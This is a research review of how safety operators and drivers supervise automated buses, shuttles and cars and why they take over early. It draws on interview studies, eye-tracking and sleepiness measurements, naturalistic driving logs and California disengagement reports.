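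MultiCAV does not isolate the effect of route knowledge on operators, because the bus's performance was also improving. Most of the operators reported trouble with left turns in the first phase, but nobody mentioned it in the second. The system had trouble with a crossing painted in rainbow colours at first, but not by the end of the first phase. By the summer the bus could respond to the traffic lights on the fast section. Contractors or council staff had also cut back vegetation that used to make it stop or swerve. A takeover that was justified in February could therefore have been unnecessary by July, even if the operator had learned nothing about the route.

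The operators helped bring about some of these improvements by filling in feedback forms and talking to the engineers on board. At crossings and in some other situations, operators had to tap icons on a tablet to override the system, and tapping them in the wrong order could cause harsh braking. An operator explained this to Fusion Processing, which corrected it. Until then, a driver could have learned to expect harsh braking at a crossing as one of the bus's habits, when his own tapping had caused it.

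The operators had also become more practised at supervising in general, and the second route differed from the first in speed, traffic and number of passengers. To isolate route learning, researchers would have to hold the software constant and compare people who knew the road with people who did not. The operators thought some of what they had learned was specific to the bus and the road. One said they would need more training for a new route or vehicle.

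### Safety drivers in China

MultiCAV's operators were volunteers who did the work for a few weeks alongside their normal jobs, and they enjoyed it. People who supervise test vehicles for a living are less positive about it. Chu and colleagues interviewed 26 safety drivers in China about their everyday work for *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023). Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera discuss these drivers in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a paper about the risks to people who supervise partly automated cars. They write that the drivers had to steer and brake in anticipation, take over early and rely heavily on what they heard from colleagues, because the algorithms were faulty and the vehicles unpredictable.

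A warning from a colleague on the previous shift lets a driver prepare for an error he has never seen. MultiCAV's operators had an easier way to learn from each other, since one could watch from the second seat while the other supervised, and at least one operator found this useful. But drivers can also keep acting on a warning after the fault has been fixed. If one driver has a fright at a junction and tells everybody, the whole team may start to take over there, and then nobody will find out that the vehicle now handles it well.

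Mukherjee and colleagues are concerned about such habits, citing the researcher Jack Stilgoe's argument that people's workarounds can conceal design flaws from manufacturers and regulators. This was less of a danger at Milton Park, where the engineers often sat a few seats away. The danger is greater if drivers have no easy way to explain why they took over, or think that nobody will read the explanation.

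*Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (He, Xia and Dai, 2025) reports a September 2023 survey from Wuhan that included a questionnaire for test operators of driverless taxis. Of the 32 operators who replied, 19 (59.4%) gave heavy traffic and congestion as the main reason for taking over. Another 18.3% named sudden situations, such as a vehicle appearing from behind an obstruction, or plants blocking the view. Bad weather, intersections and aggressive overtaking by other drivers accounted for 6.3% each, or only two people per answer.

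The researchers also had observers ride in driverless taxis in the same city for two weeks. The observers noted 85 disengagements and, like the operators, attributed them mainly to congestion. This agreement makes it more credible that operators know the circumstances in which they take over, but it does not show how many takeovers were early. In a traffic jam, an operator might take over because the taxi is stuck, because it is about to get stuck, or because someone behind is honking, and all three would be recorded as congestion.

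### What bus drivers know about a route

Drivers of conventional buses know a great deal about their routes before any automation arrives. For *It's not just a matter of getting technology into buses*, Silva and Cunha (2026) held three group discussions in early 2023 with ten bus drivers in a Portuguese metropolitan area, who averaged more than 21 years in the job. One driver with 26 years' experience said that "the city is in our heads".

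Besides the order of the streets, he knew where the potholes were, at what time of day each road caused trouble, and which detours a bus could take if a street was closed. Another driver described a cobbled street where drivers have to go very slowly in the rain, because a bus that brakes hard there will not stop. An operator with this knowledge can anticipate trouble long before it is visible. It would also improve the takeover itself, since braking hard is the obvious but wrong response to a hazard on wet cobbles.

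A safety operator has to know both the road and how the automation behaves on it. A driver with 26 years' experience might expect a delivery van outside a certain shop every morning but not know whether the bus will stop well short of it or right up against its bumper. MultiCAV's operators, by contrast, had driven mainly in London and Slough, so they probably had to learn the roads around Didcot and the bus's behaviour at the same time. One of them described learning how the bus behaves as having to "read his mind", meaning the bus's.

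Silva and Cunha's drivers had never worked with an automated bus. Their company had planned a pilot for 2020 but cancelled it because of the pandemic. The researchers showed them a short video of an automated bus on a 2.2-kilometre route with clear markings and no illegally parked cars. The drivers thought this was nothing like their own city. One predicted that supervising would be no rest for a professional, and compared it to sitting in the passenger seat while someone else drives. These are informed guesses, and the drivers have a stake in the answer because their jobs are safer if automated buses depend more on experienced drivers. Their descriptions of the roads are more reliable because they drive on them every day.

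### Tesla owners who expected the car to fail

Private motorists who supervise a Level 2 system give many of the same reasons, although they have no depot, trainer or fixed route. Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, analysed interviews from 2022 with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot, which was designed for motorways, and of Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, an unfinished system that also drove in towns. Anticipated failure was the third most frequent of 35 reasons for disengaging, with 138 mentions. A program counted mentions by searching the transcripts for pairs of key terms within ten words of each other, so one driver could account for several.

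The drivers in this category took control before the car carried out a manoeuvre, because they felt uncomfortable or did not trust it to cope. Nordhoff notes that some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary, and some of the drivers thought so too. After one of them intervened at a turn, his passenger told him the car would have made it but it had looked scary. Another believed his car would have corrected itself, but he did not want to risk waiting with a vehicle coming towards him.

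Like the bus drivers, owners also took over because of other people. They switched the system off for their passengers' sake, and one said he disengaged mostly because he worried about how the car would make other drivers feel. Some did so out of embarrassment. One driver turned FSD Beta off before a corner because a woman standing there might see the car make a stupid turn.

A single bad event could also have a lasting effect. After one owner's car braked from 80 to about 40 mph on an empty stretch of interstate, he did not use the system for the next month. Another owner kept his opinion more current by trying each new software version on the same sections of road. He stopped using a version if it did badly a few times, then tried again after the next update. The wary operator at Milton Park may never have retested the bus in this way at his T-junction.

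These shared reasons probably apply to trained operators too. Bus drivers on a supervised trial and unsupervised car owners both worry about their passengers and the people behind them, and both remember being frightened. This suggests that the reasons come more from supervising an imperfect machine in front of other people than from any particular training course.

How often owners take over is not a reliable guide to how often safety operators do. Owners who dislike the system can leave it off, whereas the trial team wanted its operators to keep the bus in automated mode as much as possible. Owners also have no trial data to lose by taking over. They drive wherever they like, and a few told Nordhoff that they were quicker to take control in unfamiliar areas because they had not seen how the system behaved there. Operators on a fixed route have this problem mainly in their first weeks.

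The owners were an unusual group too. Nordhoff recruited them through online forums and Tesla communities. Of these owners, 91% were men and 30% were engineers. Tesla had given early access to FSD Beta to the heads of owners' clubs and to drivers with high safety scores.

*(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper based on the same interviews, reported that 73 of the 103 drivers found driving less work with Autopilot. With FSD Beta, 25 of the same group found it more work and 19 found it more stressful, because they had to be ready for a mistake at any time. Autopilot made some of them complacent, and they admitted to letting their minds wander, hanging weights on the steering wheel to fool the car's attention check, and even sleeping. Motorways are easier to drive on than city streets, so the difference is not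 due to reliability alone. Still, it fits Bainbridge's warning that people may supervise a better system less well, and it is a reason not to treat an operator's early takeovers on a rough prototype as a permanent trait.

### Driving examiners in a simulated Level 3 car

In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues tested how experts would use a Level 3 system. Their eight participants were Dutch driving assessors, who train future driving examiners. In November 2024, each sat in the back of a car behind a partition, with a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road ahead. A hidden professional driver in the front imitated an automated system for traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h. Researchers call this a Wizard-of-Oz experiment.

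The assessors received 88 alerts and took control another 43 times without an alert, often to keep up with traffic. One took over because the gap in front was closing too slowly and other drivers would not understand why the car was dawdling. Another wanted to move into the left lane. The researchers treat this as good driving and suggest that a future driving test should check whether candidates take over on their own initiative when the system is holding people up.

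In these early takeovers, the assessors relied on general experience of traffic rather than knowledge of a route. Their sessions averaged a little over an hour, on whatever road was congested, and they were new to the system. MultiCAV's operators had also driven buses for years, so some of what looks like route knowledge at Milton Park may be ordinary foresight from that experience.

The figure of 43 is a poor guide to how often operators would intervene. The assessors knew that the system was simulated. They took over by pressing two buttons, and the hidden driver carried on driving, so a takeover required no skill and could hardly go wrong. Some experimenters let situations such as a large gap to the car ahead develop, which increased the number of voluntary takeovers. Thinking aloud throughout and their profession may both have kept the assessors alert. One attributed his watchfulness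 to his job, and another doubted that ordinary drivers would check their mirrors as often as he did.

It is also unclear what the assessors thought their task was. According to the 2026 version of the paper, they learned beforehand that they did not have to watch the road while the system was on. In the 2025 version, Bazilinskyy and colleagues describe the assessors' primary task as monitoring the system and taking over whenever they felt it was necessary. If the assessors had been asked to monitor the system, we would expect them to do so. Both versions list proactive takeover among the main themes, but this counts as a single finding because the participants and recordings are the same. In both, a large language model picked out the themes and quotations. The researchers ran the same prompt through other models and got broadly similar results.

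### How far to believe the answers

Interviews are useful for finding out why operators took over, since logs seldom include the reason, but they are a poor way to find out exactly when. An operator who says he takes control before the bus brakes may be right, or the bus may already have begun to slow when he touches the pedal. People notice their own decisions more easily than what happens in the half second before or after them. Flower and colleagues did not measure takeover times, so MultiCAV cannot show which is true.

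Operators also cannot say whether a particular takeover was necessary, because taking over prevents them from seeing what would have happened otherwise. The trainer said that he had not noticed a tendency to take over unnecessarily, but he also described encouraging the operators to override less in the first few laps.

MultiCAV's operators had reasons to put things favourably. First Bus had chosen them partly for their attitude, and they were proud to be the first in their depot to drive the bus. In the first round of interviews, the interviewer sensed that they were very keen to be part of the next phase. They were interviewed individually, but with only six operators a colleague could probably guess who had said what. This makes their unflattering remarks about themselves or the bus more believable, because a driver who wants to stay on the project gains nothing by admitting that he was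 scared or that he let the bus go up on the kerb.

Their answers about attention should be read with more caution. All six said that the work was never boring, and none reported trouble concentrating. In the Wuhan survey, 43.8% of the test operators felt bored and tired after an hour. If the same share of all operators felt that way and would say so, the chance that all six would deny it would be about 3% (0.562⁶), so the difference is probably not just luck. MultiCAV's operators may have been less frank, or their work may have been more interesting.

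Flower and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. On the park circuit, the operators usually had to take control several times in 12 minutes, got a short break after each run and had a colleague beside them. The bus's shortcomings may have helped to keep them alert. If so, their confidence in their ability to concentrate is weak evidence of how they would manage on a bus that rarely needed them to take over.

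## Observation and measurement of operators during their shifts

All six operators at Milton Park said they had no trouble concentrating, but nobody measured their concentration. In Linköping, Sweden, researchers fitted shuttle operators with electrodes and eye-tracking glasses. The operators were mostly wide awake, but they often failed to look where someone supervising a bus should.

*Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* (Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies of the eight operators who worked on three shuttles along a 3.7-kilometre route. The route crosses a university campus full of pedestrians and cyclists, then continues through a suburb with narrow streets. The shuttles travel at about 13 km/h and sometimes brake suddenly. The operators were bus drivers with four days of extra training from the shuttle manufacturers. They spent 60% of their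 working days on the shuttles and the rest driving city buses or trams.

### Sleep and sleepiness in Linköping

Study A took place in May 2021 and compared the first and last hours of an afternoon shift. In each hour the operators completed three laps without a break. Every five minutes they rated themselves on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). Electrodes recorded their blinks and heartbeats, because sleepy people tend to blink more slowly and have slower heart rates.

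No operator rated their sleepiness above 7, which means sleepy but able to stay awake without effort. Over 50 minutes, the ratings rose by about one point, blinks lengthened by about 12 milliseconds and heart rate fell by about four beats per minute. The ratings were not significantly higher in the last hour than in the first, although blinks were slightly longer. Operators therefore seem to have grown a little sleepier during each hour and largely recovered in between, perhaps because they could take short breaks. At that rate, one of Milton Park's two-hour turns in the driving seat would have raised sleepiness by more than two points, but the Linköping measurements stop at 55 minutes. Answering a question every five minutes may also have helped the Swedish operators stay awake.

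Study B followed the team, with one replacement, for 62 days between August and October 2023. The operators wore wristbands that tracked their sleep and rated their sleepiness and stress before and after each shift. They had slept less than six hours before 27% of shifts, but only about 1% of the sleepiness ratings reached 7, the researchers' threshold. No stress rating reached the equivalent threshold. After each shift, the operators also rated how fit they had been to drive. These ratings averaged 89 out of 100, and only one was below 50.

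Ratings at the start and end of a shift can miss a mid-shift peak in sleepiness, so the researchers also used a model that predicts sleepiness from recent sleep, time of day and hours worked. Predicted sleepiness rose above the threshold on only about 4% of shifts. In the background questionnaire, however, two of the eight operators said that at least once a month they had been so sleepy at the wheel that driving was difficult or they had to stop. The question also covered their bus and tram work, so these episodes may not have happened on the shuttles.

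Ahlström and colleagues call their results a best-case scenario. The drivers were hand-picked and healthy, and their employer took fatigue seriously when planning shifts. The bored and tired test operators in the Wuhan survey may be more typical.

### Where the operators did not look

The researchers decided in advance which directions an operator had to check at each of six places on the route. For instance, when the shuttle pulled out of a bus stop in a space shared with pedestrians, the operator had to look ahead, behind, left and right. They then hand-coded every glance in the video from the glasses.

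The operators nearly always looked ahead, but they missed 21% of the necessary looks to the left, 38% of those to the right and 58% of those to the rear. At one intersection with a zebra crossing, they failed to look behind on 88% of passes in the first hour and 94% in the last.

Tiredness late in the shift does not explain these omissions, because they were about as common in the first hour as in the last. Shorter shifts would therefore probably not have made the operators look around more. Averaged over the places where each look was necessary, operators missed 58% of looks to the rear in the first hour and 57% in the last, 21% and 22% of looks to the left, and 40% and 36% of looks to the right. The changes were larger at individual places. At a right turn where the shuttle has to give way, missed looks to the left rose from 22% to 38%, while missed looks to the right fell from 43% to 25%.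 With eight operators and three laps, there were at most 24 passes per hour at each place, so each of these changes amounts to about four passes and could easily be chance.

These figures do not directly measure missed hazards. An eye tracker records where the eyes point, but an operator can notice a cyclist out of the corner of an eye or look straight at one without registering them. The shuttles also have their own safeguards. Where they have to give way, one of the two models always stops until the operator confirms that the road is clear, and the other stops if it detects something. Operators may reasonably feel that this makes looking to the side less urgent, but if they do not look, nobody is checking whether the sensors have missed something.

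### Why an alert operator can miss a cyclist

An alert operator does not necessarily scan all around the vehicle. They can concentrate fully on the road ahead and never look behind. Suppose a shuttle is about to leave a stop and a cyclist is 10 metres behind it, riding at 18 km/h (5 metres per second). The cyclist will draw level in two seconds. An operator who checks behind can use that time to hold the shuttle at the stop, but one who looks only ahead, even if fully alert, will first see the cyclist alongside.

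Milton Park's operators may therefore have been right that they concentrated without difficulty. People can tell when they are sleepy or bored, but they have no comparable way of noticing when they failed to look, since they cannot remember a cyclist they never saw. The operators' answers are evidence about how alert they felt, but hardly any evidence about how well they scanned. The answers also do not settle whether the operators would have spotted a rare hazard late in a long spell of monitoring, which experiments have tested separately. The Linköping results do not prove that the British operators scanned badly, because the British operators drove a different bus on different roads, with a colleague beside them.

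Experience may make operators' scanning more selective. The shuttles had been running for over a year when Ahlström and colleagues recorded the operators' gaze. The researchers think the operators had probably changed where they looked as they grew more confident in the vehicles, and may have learned to anticipate situations where a shuttle would err. They could not test this because they recorded each operator's gaze on only one shift. Mobile phone use gives the idea some support. Operators spent about 10% of the time looking at their phones while the shuttle was pulling in at one bus stop, and much less elsewhere. The phone was partly a work tool, but the pattern suggests that operators had decided where they could safely look away.

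This would match Koopman's expectation that people learn separately how ready they need to be for each situation. Knowing a familiar error well enough to take over before it happens could then delay an operator's response to a new one.

The operators also spent 5% of their time looking at a screen that shows what the shuttle has detected. The screen helps them take over early, even at places with no history of errors, because they can see when the shuttle is about to brake hard and can slow it gently first. It doesn't help if the shuttle has failed to detect a pedestrian, and an operator looking at the screen is less likely to see the pedestrian through the windscreen. The screen is therefore more useful for comfort takeovers than for catching the most dangerous silent failures.

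Nothing went wrong while the researchers were recording. At other times, according to anecdotal reports, shuttles ran red lights and hit obstacles hard enough to dislodge sensors, and operators fell when a shuttle braked for oncoming traffic. Ahlström and colleagues suggest that the operators may have been looking the wrong way, not expecting trouble or relying too much on the vehicle, but nobody established which.

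### How often operators stepped in around Hamburg

Schrank and colleagues report an earlier observation study in which researchers rode along on 32 trips in three German projects, about ten hours in all. HEAT ran in a new district of central Hamburg with many pedestrians and cyclists. RealLabHH served a suburb with narrow cobbled streets. TaBuLa ran through the old town of Lauenburg, which has steep hills and sharp turns.

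| | HEAT | RealLabHH | TaBuLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides observed | 17 | 11 | 4 |
| Operator interventions per hour | 6.4 | 30.0 | 22.7 |
| Time in automated mode | 51% | 61% | 81% |
| Time in manual mode | 18% | 6% | 12% |
| Time-critical events | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Mental effort reported (0 to 150) | 79 | 55 | 55 |

The shuttles stood still for the rest of the time. *On-board operators' workplaces in real-world laboratories*, a conference abstract by Kettwich, Schrank and colleagues (2022), describes the 6 to 18% in manual mode as a share of driving time, but the fuller account shows that the total includes stops. Excluding stops, operators drove manually for between 9% (RealLabHH) and 26% (HEAT) of the time.

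The German counts, which observers made on the spot, suggest that the rate some Milton Park operators recalled, 10 to 20 takeovers per hour, is plausible for an automated bus of that period.

HEAT's operators intervened least often but reported the most effort, likely in part because their interventions took longer. They typically drove manually to get around badly parked vehicles or to keep more distance from an obstacle. In RealLabHH, operators typically cleared the shuttle to continue at a junction or after it had braked abruptly, which takes only a moment. Manual driving time per intervention was about 100 seconds in HEAT, 20 in TaBuLa and 8 in RealLabHH. These figures are rough, since giving clearance need not involve any manual driving, but they show why the number of interventions is a poor measure of workload. HEAT's busier streets and its controls may also have made the work harder,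 and three projects are too few to separate these causes.

At most 15% of the interventions in any project were time-critical, and their average safety criticality ranged from 1.6 to 1.9 on a five-point scale. This fits with Milton Park's operators saying that they took over mainly for comfort and traffic flow. Some typical interventions, such as HEAT's operators steering further away from an obstacle, were probably pre-emptive. But the published figures do not separate interventions before an error from those after one, so they cannot show how common early takeovers were.

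### Controls that make supervision harder

In October 2021, Schrank and colleagues interviewed nine operators, three from each of three projects, about their workspaces and controls. The operators had done the job for 6 to 40 months. The researchers classified 87 comments, of which 65 were negative, including 40 of the 41 about ergonomics.

The developers had designed the shuttles to run without a driver and added the operator's equipment afterwards. None of the shuttles had a proper operator's seat. In RealLabHH and TaBuLa the operators could not see all the traffic from a passenger seat, so they stood for the whole shift with a control unit hanging from their necks. HEAT's operators complained of having to bend and stretch.

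RealLabHH's touchscreen for giving clearance was next to the door, so an operator had to turn towards it to confirm that a junction was clear. One operator compared the turning between screens to a ballet performance. A layout like this can cause operators to miss looks even when they are trying hard to scan properly, and more rest or motivation would not fix that. Another operator wanted more breaks because the possibility of having to intervene was a constant stress.

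The operators also differed in how well they understood what the shuttle was doing. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the system's transparency at 1.7 in HEAT, 2.3 in RealLabHH and 4.6 in TaBuLa. Their trust ratings were roughly similar, at 2.7, 2.6 and 4.2. TaBuLa's displays may have been better, but its operators also had more experience, averaging more than two years in the job compared with 8 months in HEAT and 6 in RealLabHH. The interviews covered only three people per project, too few to show how much of the difference comes from experience.

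One of HEAT's operators wanted to hear how the manufacturer had responded to incident reports, so he could learn why errors occurred and how to avoid them. Such feedback would also help reduce unnecessary takeovers, because operators would hear when the engineers had fixed a fault.

More recent fieldwork in the United States found similar problems. Fox and Martelaro (2025), in *Real-world observations and human factors evaluation of AV shuttle operations*, observed and interviewed shuttle attendants who worked for one company in several cities. The attendants' seats lacked lower back support, and they had to twist round frequently to monitor their surroundings. The display was at an awkward height, so they had to raise their arms repeatedly to use it, which tired them and made their inputs less accurate.

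At one site, heavy traffic demands and frequent manual interventions kept the attendants' mental workload high, and they described the work as mentally and physically fatiguing. Fox and Martelaro do not report how many attendants they interviewed or how often the attendants intervened, so "frequent" could mean 6 times per hour or 30. Their account still qualifies the idea from Milton Park that having to take over regularly keeps operators alert. Regular takeovers may keep operators alert if they get a break after every run and share the shift with a colleague, but may exhaust operators who do not.

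The same researchers also observed early action in a Canadian test of a collision warning system for conventional buses. Drivers approaching pedestrian dummies on a closed site sometimes braked early by instinct, although their instructions were meant to test how quickly they reacted. Such a test can measure a driver's response to a warning only if the driver waits for it, and a good driver on a real road would often brake sooner.

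### Injuries from hard braking

Operators who let the vehicle carry on can get hurt. TechCrunch investigated injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers using reports to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American workplace safety regulator. According to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, the investigation found at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025 combined. The figure in Engadget's summary of the same investigation, dozens in 2025 alone, therefore looks too high.

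According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries from 2025 in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason. SlashGear reports that Zoox's drivers were still complaining of excessive braking in July 2026.

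Zoox told TechCrunch that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few compared with the millions of test miles its vehicles had driven. That may be true, but none of these accounts gives the miles or working hours needed to calculate an injury rate. The number of injuries could also rise without the cars getting worse. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* reports that injuries increased as the companies, Waymo in particular, expanded into new cities and drove more test miles.

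An early takeover might prevent these injuries to the operator's neck and back, as well as other harm. Test drivers therefore have a good reason to take over early, but the reports contain no evidence that they do so to protect themselves. In many of these cases they probably could not have. If a car brakes for debris that does not exist, the driver sees an empty road and has no cue to take over. BGR also describes sudden stops in which the automation shut down because of an internal fault, and these too can come without any visible warning. A driver could avoid the jolt only by remembering that the car had braked at the same place before, because the whiplash may already have happened by the time the driver can react to the braking.

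## What driving logs and simulated replays show about takeovers

Vehicle logs can time a takeover to within a fraction of a second, which operators' memories and observers' notes cannot do, but logs do not record what the driver was expecting. Researchers have tried to fill that gap with measurements of the car's motion, drivers' own notes, and simulations of what the vehicle would have done if nobody had taken over.

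### The ADAS-TO collection

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, describe ADAS-TO, a collection of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars, recorded during everyday driving rather than in an experiment. The recordings come from openpilot, a driver-assistance system that people can add to their own cars. Openpilot was driving in about a third of the clips, and in the rest it only recorded while the carmaker's own system drove. Each clip covers the 10 seconds before the automation disengaged and the 10 seconds after.

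About 60% of these takeovers had an obvious purpose, because the driver was about to turn, change lanes, or stop for a red light or stop sign. Many of them resemble planned takeovers, since the driver knew in advance that the system could not do what came next. Wang and Zhou excluded this 60% and kept 6,206 takeovers in which the car carried on in its lane or behind another vehicle. The sorting required judgement, and when reviewers relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, their labels matched the originals 79% of the time.

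### Why acting before disengagement is not anticipation

In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the automation disengaged. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, in which a car at 20 metres per second travels 1.6 metres. That is too short to conclude that two-thirds of the drivers saw trouble coming.

The driver's action comes shortly before the disengagement mostly because of how the systems switch off. When the driver presses the brake, the car registers the press and then disengages the automation. If the driver presses a cancel button and then brakes, the braking comes after the disengagement, even if the driver saw the problem just as early. Recording delays can also change the order when the two events are this close together.

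To measure anticipation, researchers would have to compare the time of the driver's action with the time of the error. Suppose one driver brakes two seconds after the car should have started slowing, and another brakes three seconds before the car would have made the same error. Both might show a lead of 0.08 seconds. The second driver's log contains no time for the error because the takeover prevented it.

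### Time to collision keeps falling after a takeover

Wang and Zhou also examined what happened after the driver took control. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was closing on a vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

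Time to collision can keep falling even when a driver brakes sensibly, so a fall doesn't necessarily mean the drivers made matters worse. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 seconds. If neither car brakes, that time falls by one second every second.

Braking reduces the closing speed, which raises the time to collision, but the gap is still shrinking, which lowers it. If *s* is the gap, *c* the closing speed and *b* the relative deceleration (the rate at which the closing speed falls), then

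rate of change of time to collision = −1 + (*s* × *b*) ÷ *c*².

The time to collision therefore starts to rise only when the relative deceleration exceeds *c*² ÷ *s*, which in the example is 25 ÷ 20 = 1.25 metres per second squared.

If the driver brakes more gently than that, reducing the closing speed by 1 metre per second every second, then after 1.1 seconds the gap is about 15 metres and the closing speed is 3.9 metres per second. The time to collision has fallen from 4 seconds to just under 3.9. It then begins to rise, and the car stops closing when the gap is 7.5 metres. This takeover would count towards the 78.5%, even though nobody on board would have been alarmed.

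Waiting makes the task harder. If the driver in the example waits one second, the gap shrinks to 15 metres and the time to collision falls to 3 seconds. The relative deceleration needed to stop the gap shrinking rises to 25 ÷ 15, or about 1.7 metres per second squared.

Conflicts continue after the driver takes control. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the cases in which the car was closing on the vehicle ahead took more than 2.1 seconds to resolve, and that about a quarter were still unresolved after five seconds. They counted a case as resolved once, for at least a second, the car had stopped closing or the time to collision had returned to its earlier level. The estimates are uncertain because the recording lost track of the vehicle ahead in 772 cases, and Wang and Zhou had to assume that those cases would have developed like the others. The logs also cannot show whether the automation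 would have done better or worse if the driver had left it on.

Some of the takeovers were more serious. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 cases with extreme values, such as a very short time to collision or very hard braking. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path, and in 40% of those 323, the time to collision fell below two seconds after the takeover.

In 97 of the 323 cases, the vehicle was visible on video but was missing from the recorded signals, appeared in them late, or did not match them. These cases look like silent failures, but the signals do not prove that the carmaker's system missed the vehicle, because openpilot could not record which vehicle that system had selected to follow.

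### Looming and excess looming

Looming measures how quickly a car ahead appears to grow, which a driver can notice without knowing the gap or the closing speed. Wang and Zhou define it as the closing speed divided by the gap, which is the inverse of the time to collision. In the example, looming is 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 per second.

Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to 822 cases in which the driver had followed the same vehicle for at least five seconds after taking over. In this model, a driver brakes twice as hard when looming doubles, if speed and gap stay the same. They then applied the model to the period before the takeover, when the automation was still driving. Starting from the car's position and speed at one moment, they simulated one second of human driving behind the real vehicle ahead and compared the result with what the automation had done.

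Excess looming is the amount by which the real looming exceeds the simulated looming. Suppose the real car is now 20 metres behind and closing at 5 metres per second. The simulated human has eased off slightly and is 20.1 metres behind, closing at 4.8 metres per second. Looming is 0.250 per second in the real car and 0.239 in the simulation, so excess looming is about 0.011 per second. If the real looming is lower, excess looming is zero.

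Drivers were more likely to take over when excess looming was higher. Wang and Zhou analysed 1,887 episodes of closing, of which 308 ended in disengagement within three seconds. Each additional 0.01 per second of excess looming was associated with about 20% higher odds of disengagement in the next quarter-second, after allowing for speed, closing speed and looming itself. The chance of disengagement in any quarter-second averaged 1.8% in this sample, and a 20% increase in the odds would raise it to about 2.2%.

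That is a small change, and excess looming also added little to prediction. Wang and Zhou scored their statistical model on how well it ranked the moments just before a takeover above other moments, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding excess looming raised the score from 0.756 to 0.765. A more flexible model that used the car's recent motion but not excess looming did about as well.

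The result still supports the idea that drivers compare the automation with what they would have done themselves, which is also the basis of Zhong and colleagues' model of takeovers. But Wang and Zhou studied only episodes in which the gap was already closing, so their analysis is more informative about drivers who respond to what they see than about those who act on what they remember. For example, this part of the data would not include a driver who knows that the car brakes late for queues at a certain exit and takes over before it starts closing on one.

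### Drivers' reasons, recorded on the spot

Earlier studies of ordinary driving sorted takeovers in several ways, but none separated pre-emptive takeovers from reactive ones. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) summarises two of these classifications, both based on a large American collection of recordings.

One study, from 2023, examined 739 takeovers by 16 drivers of Teslas and Cadillacs. A computer grouped them by similarity into normal, braking, accelerating and evasive takeovers. The other, from 2021, examined 428 disengagements by 14 Cadillac drivers. It classified the reasons for the driver-initiated ones as strategic (such as leaving the motorway), manoeuvring (such as overtaking) or moment-to-moment control. In both studies, researchers had to infer the reasons from the recordings.

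Schwager and colleagues instead asked drivers about their interventions. Seventeen Porsche employees commuted for a week in cars with a Level 1 system, which controlled speed but not steering. The system used a map and a camera to slow for bends, roundabouts and lower speed limits. After each intervention, the drivers recorded a voice note explaining what they had done and why.

The drivers intervened 3,335 times in 93 hours, about once every 1.7 minutes. With each driver weighted equally, 53.7% of the interventions came from personal preference, most often a wish to go faster or slower on a straight road. Another 27.7% were responses to traffic situations that the system was not designed to handle, such as red lights, and 12.3% corrected wrong information from the map or sensors. The count includes changes to the set speed with a lever, which leave the automation on, so the intervention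 rate is not comparable with the takeover rates of shuttle operators.

Some of these interventions were anticipatory. The system did not accelerate until it had passed a sign with a higher speed limit, and some drivers pressed the accelerator before reaching the sign. These cases made up roughly 7% of interventions. The drivers knew the system would wait and did not want it to, although it was working as designed.

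Drivers' preferences also varied widely. Six of the 17 drivers made more than 80% of the interventions to brake later for a lower speed limit. If safety operators differ as much, many takeovers at one spot may reflect who was on shift more than how the vehicle drove. Operators should have less freedom to follow their own preferences, since their job is to test the system, but Milton Park's operators also took over to drive the way they thought a bus should be driven.

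### Who started the takeovers in California

California's annual reports, which go back to 2014, do cover professional test drivers. In *Autonomous Vehicles: Disengagements, Accidents and Reaction Times*, Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) counted 460,097 miles of automated driving in the first reporting period, which ended in November 2015. Google's cars drove 92% of those miles. Google reported an average of about 1.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles, and Mercedes-Benz reported 980.

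Only those two companies separated disengagements started by the driver from those started by the system. Dixit and colleagues found that the monthly rates of the two kinds tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.73. They attribute this mainly to drivers losing trust in the system and taking over sooner after seeing it disengage often. That is plausible, but the correlation does not establish it. A bad software version or a month on difficult roads would also raise both rates, and pooling two companies whose rates differed almost 900-fold would make the rates correlate.

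Later researchers disagreed about what share of disengagements people had started. Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, cite one study in which people started about half of the disengagements in 2014–16 at Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project. They cite another, by Boggs and colleagues, in which people started 25% of disengagements across several companies up to 2018. Yet Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, say Boggs and colleagues found that people started more disengagements than the systems did. Zhang, Yang and Zhou also analysed reports from 2014 to 2020 themselves, and found that test drivers started 7,761 of 9,511 disengagements, or 82%.

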